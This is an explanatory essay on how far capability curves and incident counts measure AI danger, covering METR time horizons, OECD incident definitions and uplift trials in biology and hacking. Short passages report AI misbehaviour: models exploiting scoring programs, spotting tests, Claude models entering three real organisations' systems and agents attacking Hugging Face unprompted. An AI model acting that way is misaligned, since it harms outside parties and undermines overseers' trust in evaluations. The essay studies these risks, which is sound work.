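# Capability Curves and Risk Indicators as Guides to How Dangerous AI Is

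## What separates a capability from a risk

Researchers, companies and governments use capability curves and risk indicators to judge how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. A capability curve plots what AI systems can do in tests over a number of years. A risk indicator is any quantity that people use as an indirect measure of the level of risk, such as the number of accidents in a year or the share of test runs in which a model breaks a rule.

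Test scores and recorded incidents both rose in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, noted that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. It also noted that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably finish some coding jobs that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index.

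Neither rise shows how dangerous AI was that year, or whether it was more dangerous than the year before. Winning a gold medal in mathematics does no harm, and 362 counts only the events that one database recorded, out of an unknown total, while AI use was growing quickly. Judging danger from either one requires several more pieces of information, and the terms for them come partly from AI research and partly from the older field of industrial safety.

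### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A model has a capability, roughly, if it would usually succeed at a task when it tried. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) use this definition in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* and distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are a model's behavioural tendencies. Their example is a model that could talk someone through developing a biological weapon but declines to.

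The condition "when it tried" matters when interpreting test results. A model that passes a fair test has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have had poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Bengio and colleagues accordingly define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions".

A propensity is how often a system behaves in a given bad way when it has the chance. It need not change with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models would use dangerous tools if they had them, found that propensity was largely independent of general capability. If that holds widely, a rising capability curve is not evidence that models behave better or worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young expect propensities to matter more over time, because inability will prevent fewer and fewer dangerous acts.

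Capability and propensity leave out the people involved and the setting in which a model is used. A model that obediently helps a criminal does harm without disobeying anyone, as Carter Musheno points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires companies to consider propensities and "affordances" as well as capabilities. Affordances are roughly the tools, access and permissions that a system has to act with. A model in charge of a company's servers poses different risks from the same model in a chat window.

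### Hazard, harm and incident

Safety engineers distinguish the source of a danger from the harm it causes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies their vocabulary to advanced AI. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The EU's AI Act defines risk the same way (European Commission, *Article 3*). A tank of chlorine is a hazard even if it never leaks. A leak is a hazardous event, and a worker's damaged lungs are harm. The risk depends largely on things outside the tank, such as how sound the valves are and how many people live downwind.

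For AI, governments have worked out shared definitions through the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four sorts of harm:

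- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same definition as an AI incident, except that the harm has not happened and the development, use or malfunction "could plausibly lead to an AI incident".

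These categories are wide. Health includes mental health, harm to property includes damage to a company's reputation, and a developer can cause an incident before anyone uses the product, for instance by infringing copyright in training. Perset and Aranda add grades above the plain incident (a "serious" incident covers deaths, and a "disaster" may overwhelm a community's capacity to cope), but a death and a copyright breach each count as one incident in a raw total.

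A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The OECD classes near misses as AI hazards, but *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, includes them among the incidents that can be worth investigating. Because "incident" can mean only events that caused harm or can also include near misses, two databases can have very different totals for the same year without either being wrong.

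During cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations because the test environments were misconfigured. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI events, labels this an "incident" because the harm actually occurred and was not just potential. If a firewall had stopped the models at the last step, the OECD would presumably have labelled it a "hazard", even though the models' abilities would have been the same.

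The OECD's "AI hazard" also differs somewhat from the engineer's "hazard", because it means an event or circumstance rather than a source of harm like the tank. Perset and Aranda count elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards, but the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a system that finds its entries in news reports. A powerful model kept on a server without incident will seldom make the news, so it can be a hazard in the engineer's sense for years without being counted.

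### A strong model nobody misuses and a weak one somebody does

One hypothetical model can find and exploit flaws in a large company's network, but its developer restricts access and nobody has used it for an attack. Another is several years out of date and can do little more than write a passable email in someone else's style. A gang uses it to impersonate a finance director, and a firm transfers $2 million to a fraudulent account.

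The strong model scores far above the weak one on a capability test. The incident record puts them in the opposite order, because the weak model has caused one incident and the strong model none. Which model is riskier depends on how likely and how severe future harm is, and neither source gives those numbers. Suppose there is a 1 in 500 chance in the coming year that someone gets past the strong model's access controls and does $5 billion of damage. Multiplying probability by severity gives an expected loss of $10 million. Suppose also that gangs use the weak model to commit two frauds a year, with losses totaling $4 million. On these invented figures the strong model is riskier, though it has hurt nobody. If the developer then tightens the controls until the chance of an attack is 1 in 5,000, the strong model's expected loss falls to $1 million. The weak model is now riskier, though neither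 model's capabilities nor the incident record has changed. In both cases, the strong model would most likely cause no incidents that year.

The definitions call risk a "combination" of the two quantities, and multiplication is only one way to combine them. Someone who thinks a $5 billion loss is worse than 2,500 losses of $2 million, because no insurer or hospital system could absorb it, will give severity extra weight. What would have happened anyway also matters. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" for the increase that a model brings beyond the risk from existing models and other technologies. If the gang could have written its own email, very little of the $2 million harm is due to AI, even though AI was involved in most of it.

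According to the CSIS paper, the strong model's skill becomes a danger when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. A cyber skill is more dangerous against a company with poor defences, or in the hands of someone who already has the money and the target but lacks the expertise. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that capabilities "are only indicators of risk, not measures of risk".

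### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before something goes wrong, and a lagging indicator changes afterward. HSE wrote its 2006 guide because too many firms relied on failure data and so learned of weaknesses only from accidents. HSE asked firms to set one indicator of each kind for every important safeguard. For a plant's alarms, a leading indicator might be the share that engineers test on schedule, and a lagging one the number that fail when needed. HSE takes small failures seriously because chance alone often decides whether a failure ends in a minor upset or a catastrophe.

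The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is not clear-cut. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, found three inconsistent ways of sorting indicators in HSE's examples. An alarm that fails during a routine test is a leading indicator under HSE's formal definition, because a check found the fault, but a lagging one if "lagging" means that a safeguard has failed. Hopkins concluded that leading and lagging are relative terms. The same is true in AI. When a company catches someone trying to get malware out of its model, the detection is a lagging indicator of the failure to deter that person and a leading indicator of any attack that might have followed.

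Hopkins thought it more useful to ask whether events happen often enough to calculate a rate. A whole industry has enough deaths in a year for its fatality rate to be meaningful. A single site may go many years without a death, so its managers have to count something more common, such as leaks. AI-assisted fraud is common enough to count directly, but an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national power grid is not, so anyone worried about such an attack has to watch for its precursors.

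The precursors must belong to the hazard being assessed. Hopkins points to the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia, which had an excellent record on injuries that kept people off work but managed its major hazards badly and later exploded. Slips and falls are not precursors to explosions. He adds that no one in the airline business would judge air safety by how often staff hurt themselves at work. Likewise, a falling count of chatbot blunders would be poor evidence about the risk from biological weapons.

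Capability curves are often treated as leading indicators, and in one sense they are, since a model has to be able to do something before anyone can use it for that purpose. But HSE's leading indicators track whether safeguards still work. A capability curve is closer to a record of how much chlorine is on a site, which is worth knowing but doesn't show whether the valves work.

### What an anchor is for

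Gradual change is easy to miss because people tend to compare the present with the recent past, which already includes most of the change. An indicator that grows by 3 per cent a month looks much the same from one month to the next, but after a year it is up by 43 per cent, and after five years it is nearly six times its starting value.

An anchor is a fixed series against which to judge the present. It works only if the thing it measures stays the same, and in AI it often doesn't. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes benchmark saturation, in which models score so close to the maximum that a standard test can no longer tell them apart. A saturated test makes a particularly bad anchor because its line goes flat while the models keep improving, and readers may mistake the flat line for good news.

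### Four questions for any series

A series of AI figures is a useful guide to danger if it tracks danger, can be compared from year to year, gives early warning, and does not depend on how hard anyone looked.

A data series tracks danger only if it changes when the probability or severity of harm changes. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results alone do not reliably predict real-world risk. For example, Murray and colleagues reported in 2025 that no existing cybersecurity benchmark linked a given score to a given threat, such as whether a model could run a ransomware attack by itself. Incident totals relate more directly to harm, but they combine harms of very different sizes and sometimes include failed attempts.

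Comparing incidents across years requires consistent definitions and methods, and a denominator such as the number of uses, runs or users. In November 2024 the OECD's monitor changed how it classifies events, and the OECD has been relabelling older entries to make the series consistent. The AI Incident Database's total rose by about 55 per cent from 2024 to 2025, so if AI use grew by more than that, recorded incidents per use fell. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurance for AI might work, an index of usage rises substantially faster than an index of incidents. The study bases this on three yearly data points and cautions that a falling ratio leaves the absolute level of risk unknown. A user deciding whether to trust a product needs the rate of incidents, while a government planning for the damage needs the total.

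Records of past harm are least useful for early warning. Past incidents will not resemble future ones, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes with a comparison to financial markets, and a new model may fail in ways that no older one did. Capability tests can be run before harm occurs, but a test that warns of every conceivable use of a model gives little help in deciding what to guard against.

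Capability curves and risk indicators both depend on how hard people look. The OECD says that its news-based count probably covers only a subset of AI incidents and hazards worldwide, so the count would rise in a year when journalists took more interest in AI, even if nothing else had changed. The effect on capability scores is easier to overlook. A model's performance varies a good deal with its instructions, its tools, the time allowed and the skill of the person running it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have more often been able to tell a test from real use, which means that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Low incident counts and low scores on tests for dangerous abilities may therefore reflect a lack of effort to find incidents or bring out those abilities.

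## What capability curves measure

The nearest thing AI has to a fixed series is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, that plots the "time horizon" of leading models against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), with estimates going back to models from 2019. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, has compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the long record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and thinks it could play the same role for AI risk. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the Keeling Curve records a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that people can criticise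 and improve.

### How METR gets a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. About four people attempt a typical task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 29 per cent of tasks it had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

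The suite that METR adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR gives the model these instructions and software that lets it use tools, and runs it about six times on each task. Staff then look for runs in which the model exploited the scoring program without doing the work, and re-score them.

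The last step is to fit a curve. If *p* is the chance that the model succeeds and *t* is the human time for the task, METR's original formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. α stands for how able the model is, and β is how much the left side falls each time task length doubles. At 50 per cent success the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2 to the power α/β. At 80 per cent success the odds are 4 to 1 and the left side is 1.386, so the horizon is 2 to the power (α − 1.386)/β.

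Take an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and measure *t* in minutes.

| Time a person needs | Model's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 86% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 65% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 35% |
| 512 minutes | 23% |

The model's 50 per cent horizon is 128 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon is about 26 minutes. For someone who needs the job done properly four times out of five, the relevant figure is therefore about 26 minutes, rather than the headline 128.

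The 80 per cent figure is also not an entirely separate measurement. Two numbers, α and β, fix the whole curve, so results on long tasks affect the estimate for short ones. If a model improves only at very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the model's 80 per cent horizon can fall. One of the original paper's main authors acknowledged this in a note on METR's site, and added that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

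### What a two-hour horizon means

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would need for the task, not how long the AI can work unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A 50 per cent time horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, and a model may always succeed at some of those tasks and always fail at others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across the data. All of a model's runs on a given task ended the same way in 83 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. This matters for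 judging danger because an attacker who finds a task on which the model always succeeds has much better than even odds.

The human in the comparison is a newcomer, more like a newly hired freelance contractor than an employee who knows the project. METR's tasks are also neater than most work, with clear goals and answers that a program can check. Models performed substantially worse when METR graded their work as a whole instead of by program. The hours apply mainly to software. The same method gives similar horizons in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for using a computer by sight, partly because models process images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

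### When the long tasks ran out

METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The 95 per cent confidence interval, meaning the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The METR author quoted above had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Opus 4.6 followed about ten weeks later, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

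The intervals widened because the models were close to the limit of what the test could measure. To locate the point where success falls to 50 per cent, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that few such tasks were left by early 2026, and that the human times for the longest tasks were more often guesses. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still saw the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. METR judged that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend and probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks,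 but it based the first judgment partly on information from Anthropic.

METR published a replacement on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, which the paper also included. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, when a year earlier models had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects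 that trends on such work will stay hard to establish.

### What the curve leaves out

In 2025 METR wrote that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense" but that it was unclear how this related to real-world impact. The chart omits four things that determine how dangerous a model is, although journalists and investors have often read it as a picture of AI in general.

First, a capability curve does not reflect who uses the model. A model's point on the chart is at the same height whether the developer sells the model to anyone with a credit card or gives access only to 50 vetted firms. Leaked weights would not move the point either.

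Purpose is missing too. The suite does contain cybersecurity tasks, but METR pools them with ordinary programming, and a model that improved only at building websites could climb the chart. (Separate horizons for hacking tasks come closer to tracking a particular threat.)

METR tries to bring out the best a model can do, so its scores don't measure how often the company's filters would stop a criminal from getting the same work out of the model. Sometimes a safeguard may also affect the score itself. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks in the original suite. There were only six, mostly from hacking contests, and the paper suggests that Anthropic may have been careful about teaching the model to hack. If so, that caution partly explains the failures. Because there are so few tasks of this length, a developer could also easily raise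 its model's score by training on hacking contests.

Fourth, capability curves leave out the strength of the defences an AI would face. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so no security team notices an intrusion halfway through and changes the passwords.

Propensity is absent for a different reason. METR deliberately removes some of the evidence of it. When staff re-score a run in which the model cheated, the horizon becomes a better measure of ability, but a model that cheats in one run out of 50 can then have the same horizon as one that cheats in one out of three.

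### Is an hour a real unit?

METR's scale is easy to understand because it uses minutes and hours, but equal steps on it may not be equal gains in ability. The chart's axis is logarithmic, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by refitting METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, estimating the shape of the relationship from the data. They found that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, so extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their version predicted held-out results better than the standard one on all 12 measures they tried, and it moved some models' horizons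 outside METR's published intervals.

In other settings, the time a task takes humans may not predict at all how hard it is for AI. OpenAI found no correlation between its models' success on freelance programming jobs and the jobs' prices, which should reflect the hours involved. The METR author who reports this says the reason is still unknown. METR found only a weak connection between human time and difficulty on tasks that involve understanding video.

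METR has conceded much of the statistical point. The same author wrote that a more flexible curve would be better, but that METR wanted a method people could follow, had too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and already runs some 300,000 curve fits in its analysis. The author's main defence was that the important result was the slope of the trend, not the level of any single model. Horizons range from seconds to hours, so a factor-of-two error in one model hardly changes the slope.

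*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous analyst, supports that defence. It allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, which METR had treated as exact. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the timings were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that remains untested.

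### Is the growth exponential?

In the formula, adding β to α doubles the horizon. The invented model above goes from 128 minutes to 256 when its α rises from 4.2 to 4.8, and the same increase would take a model with a two-minute horizon to four minutes. A straight-line rise in α therefore produces exponential growth in hours. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the α values from their own fit, after rescaling them, and got points almost identical to those on METR's logarithmic chart. So the claim that capability is growing exponentially depends partly on the choice to measure it in hours. Measured in log-odds, the same models improve at a steady pace. Both measures are valid, but inferring danger from the shape of either curve requires knowing how harm depends on the quantity plotted.

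Researchers disagree about what kind of curve fits the hours themselves. METR compared straight-line, hyperbolic and exponential trends on models released from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fitted best by far, with a doubling every six to seven months. Critics fitted an S-shaped curve instead in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, and found that growth had already started to slow. They did not offer this as a firm forecast, but wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. METR objects to S-curves in general because the early part of one looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The evidence so far favors METR, since Kinniment and colleagues still found exponential growth in November.

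The critics still have a point about fragility, because the growth rate has changed. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post written after METR revised its estimates in January 2026, estimated that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Its writer expected growth to return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. At the faster pace, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and grows 100-fold in two years. If it doubled every six to seven months, it would grow 11- to 16-fold over the same period.

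Some of the acceleration may be confined to the kind of work METR tests. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

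Horizons could also grow faster than exponentially. The METR author thinks there is a good argument for this, since an AI that matched people at everything would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. But there is little data on how sharply the curve would bend. In one well-known forecasting model, changing only that assumption moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

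### Epoch AI's index and real work

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school examinations, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. This lets Epoch use tests in many subjects without measuring how long people take to complete them. But a point on the index has no meaning outside it, so readers can't picture a gain of ten points the way they can picture a four-hour job.

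A high score on a composite index does not guarantee practical competence. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also finds a gap between test scores and real work. Naam used the index to extend METR's horizons to newer models, then compared the results with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At 80 per cent success, the extended horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, Naam's reconstruction gives 26.7 hours, against internal estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The exact ratios are unreliable because Naam had to convert one scale into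 another, and critics have pointed to impossible tasks in the internal data. But OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, and METR had found a similar shortfall on messier work.

### Putting the four questions to the curves

Capability curves track danger only where a lack of technical skill limits attackers. A longer time horizon adds nothing to an email fraud, but it plausibly raises the probability of harm from an intrusion that would take a skilled team a week. The size of that increase depends on factors the chart omits.

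METR's estimates are easier to compare across years than most AI figures, because METR can run older models on new tasks. In its January revision, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. However, METR could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models, because some had been withdrawn and the oldest, such as GPT-2, would have needed a different set-up. In March it also corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the measurements.

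Capability curves are most useful for early warning, but even there people have underestimated how fast they rise. In mid-January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that. The curves give planners some notice that models will soon be able to do long software jobs, but don't indicate which misuse will follow. The notice can also come late, because an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and METR skips some models. Its list of recent models without a horizon estimate included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

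A curve also depends on the effort put into measuring it, and METR is limited partly by how many hard tasks it can afford to build. Writing tasks and timing people were so expensive that the original team did only the work needed for a solid result. By the time Mythos 5 arrived, METR would have needed more hard tasks to measure the model's capability by testing alone.

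## The steps between a test score and harm

Many readers go straight from a longer time horizon to a greater danger. "Capability is rising, so risk is rising" leaves out most of its own steps. Written out, the argument is:

1. A model that does better on a test also does better at the real task.
2. It gives someone uplift, meaning that the person can achieve more with the model than with the tools they already have.
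3. Someone who is willing to do harm uses it.
4. The safeguards on the model and the defences of its targets do not keep pace.
5. The result is serious harm.

The conclusion requires all five steps to hold. Someone who thinks each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think there is only about a 33 per cent chance that all five hold. A 33 per cent chance of serious harm would still alarm most people. But a capability curve is evidence about test performance, and it supports a conclusion about harm only as far as the other steps hold.

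### From the test to the real task

Test problems are usually tidier than real ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on self-contained hacking problems, which cover only some of the abilities a real attack needs, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI also put models into a mock network where an attack takes several stages. The models increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages but seldom the other two.

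A test can also leave out obstacles that a real target would have. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test environment where Anthropic had removed some of a modern browser's security features.

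This gap can close quickly, though. Given the same flaws, Claude Mythos produced working attacks 181 times. Hacking tests are also closer to real hacking than most tests are to the tasks they represent, because both consist of running code on a computer. During misconfigured tests in 2026, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. Scores carry over less easily to tasks that involve manual work, equipment and living material.

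### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Researchers have measured uplift in biology by giving the same task to people with and without AI. AISI asked non-experts to write step-by-step laboratory instructions for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who used the internet alone.

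Odds compare successes with failures, so an odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply a success rate of 34 per cent in the other group, or 3.4 times as high. If half of the internet group had succeeded, it would imply 82 per cent, which is less than twice as high. AISI gives the ratio without the two success rates beside it, so the size of the practical difference is unclear.

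*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a similar effect on computer-based problems. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, an odds ratio of 4.16.

Both studies assessed only written answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly divided 153 people, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, each person had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus, without technical instruction from staff. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people finished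 all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63 per cent of those without, a statistically significant difference. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

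The trial found no significant difference, but so few people finished that it could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36 per cent of the time. The trial does make a very large effect unlikely, since an AI that made beginners four times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task would be well outside the estimated range.

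Part of the gap between written and practical results may come from the beginners. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also often gave wrong details on one of the harder tasks, and a beginner may be unable to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

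The trial could therefore understate how much AI would help a more practised user. One of the people who ran the trial adds in METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and all the models in it are now more than a year old.

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices and will come first. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research nonprofit GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), AI agents may already be changing what experts can do, because they can run specialised biological AI tools, letting an expert test far more designs. A comparable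 trial with experts would be harder to run because, as METR notes, teams of experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the research is new.

On this evidence, AI in 2025 clearly helped beginners to write a plan, and helped them modestly, if at all, to carry one out.

### Someone has to want to do it

For some attacks, those most able to carry them out seem to have little wish to do so. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that would cause $100 billion of economic damage. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but fear of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them outside open conflict. It isn't clear that better AI would change that restraint.

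Lone hackers have shown less restraint. Halstead and Righetti, also at GovAI, note that from 1998 to 2005 individuals regularly released computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. These worms infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security later made such attacks much harder, and states have been behind the recent major ones. If AI made such attacks easier again, Halstead and Righetti expect that many people would launch them.

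The premise also assumes that a person decides to attack. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* describes those agents as "rogue." When an agent attacks without being asked, the number of willing criminals is irrelevant, and we need to estimate the model's propensity to attack on its own.

### Safeguards, patches and the attacker's head start

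AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. But jailbreaks have become much harder to find for some models. In AISI's tests with requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

Progress has been much slower for other kinds of misuse and for other companies' models. When AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack, ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into defences. Evaluators therefore have to check whether safeguards are keeping pace for each model, and capability curves are little help.

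Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to protect. Users can easily remove a model's trained refusals, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. AISI put the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones at four to eight months. Strong safeguards on a closed model can therefore delay misuse of a new ability without preventing it. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare.

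The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Halstead and Righetti examine this for worms. AI can help attackers find software flaws and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It can also help software companies find the same flaws and write patches, but a patch protects only the people who install it, and AI does less to speed up installation. For widely used software, Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90 per cent of patches are in place between two weeks and three months after release. They expect the danger to rise in that interval when a more capable model comes out. After about 6 to 12 months, defenders may start to gain, because companies can use the same AI to fix new software before selling it. Halstead and Righetti consider the longer-run effect ambiguous.

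*Tipping the Scales* (2025) gives a reason to expect attackers to keep an advantage. The most capable AI is expensive to run, and a defender has to protect all of its systems, while an attacker can spend the same money attacking one part of them. If the cost of running frontier models keeps growing, defenders may be unable to afford the best ones everywhere they need them.

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) about giving trusted defenders a new model four months before everyone else. The median respondent in each group thought this would reduce the risk compared with immediate open release. But respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months was enough.

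### How much damage follows

An attack can succeed without causing a disaster. GovAI estimates that to cause $100 billion in damage, an attack on the American power grid would have to leave around 100 million people without electricity for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

Worms have come closer to that scale. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two worms released in 2017 caused damage of about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya). WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya was designed to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion of damage.

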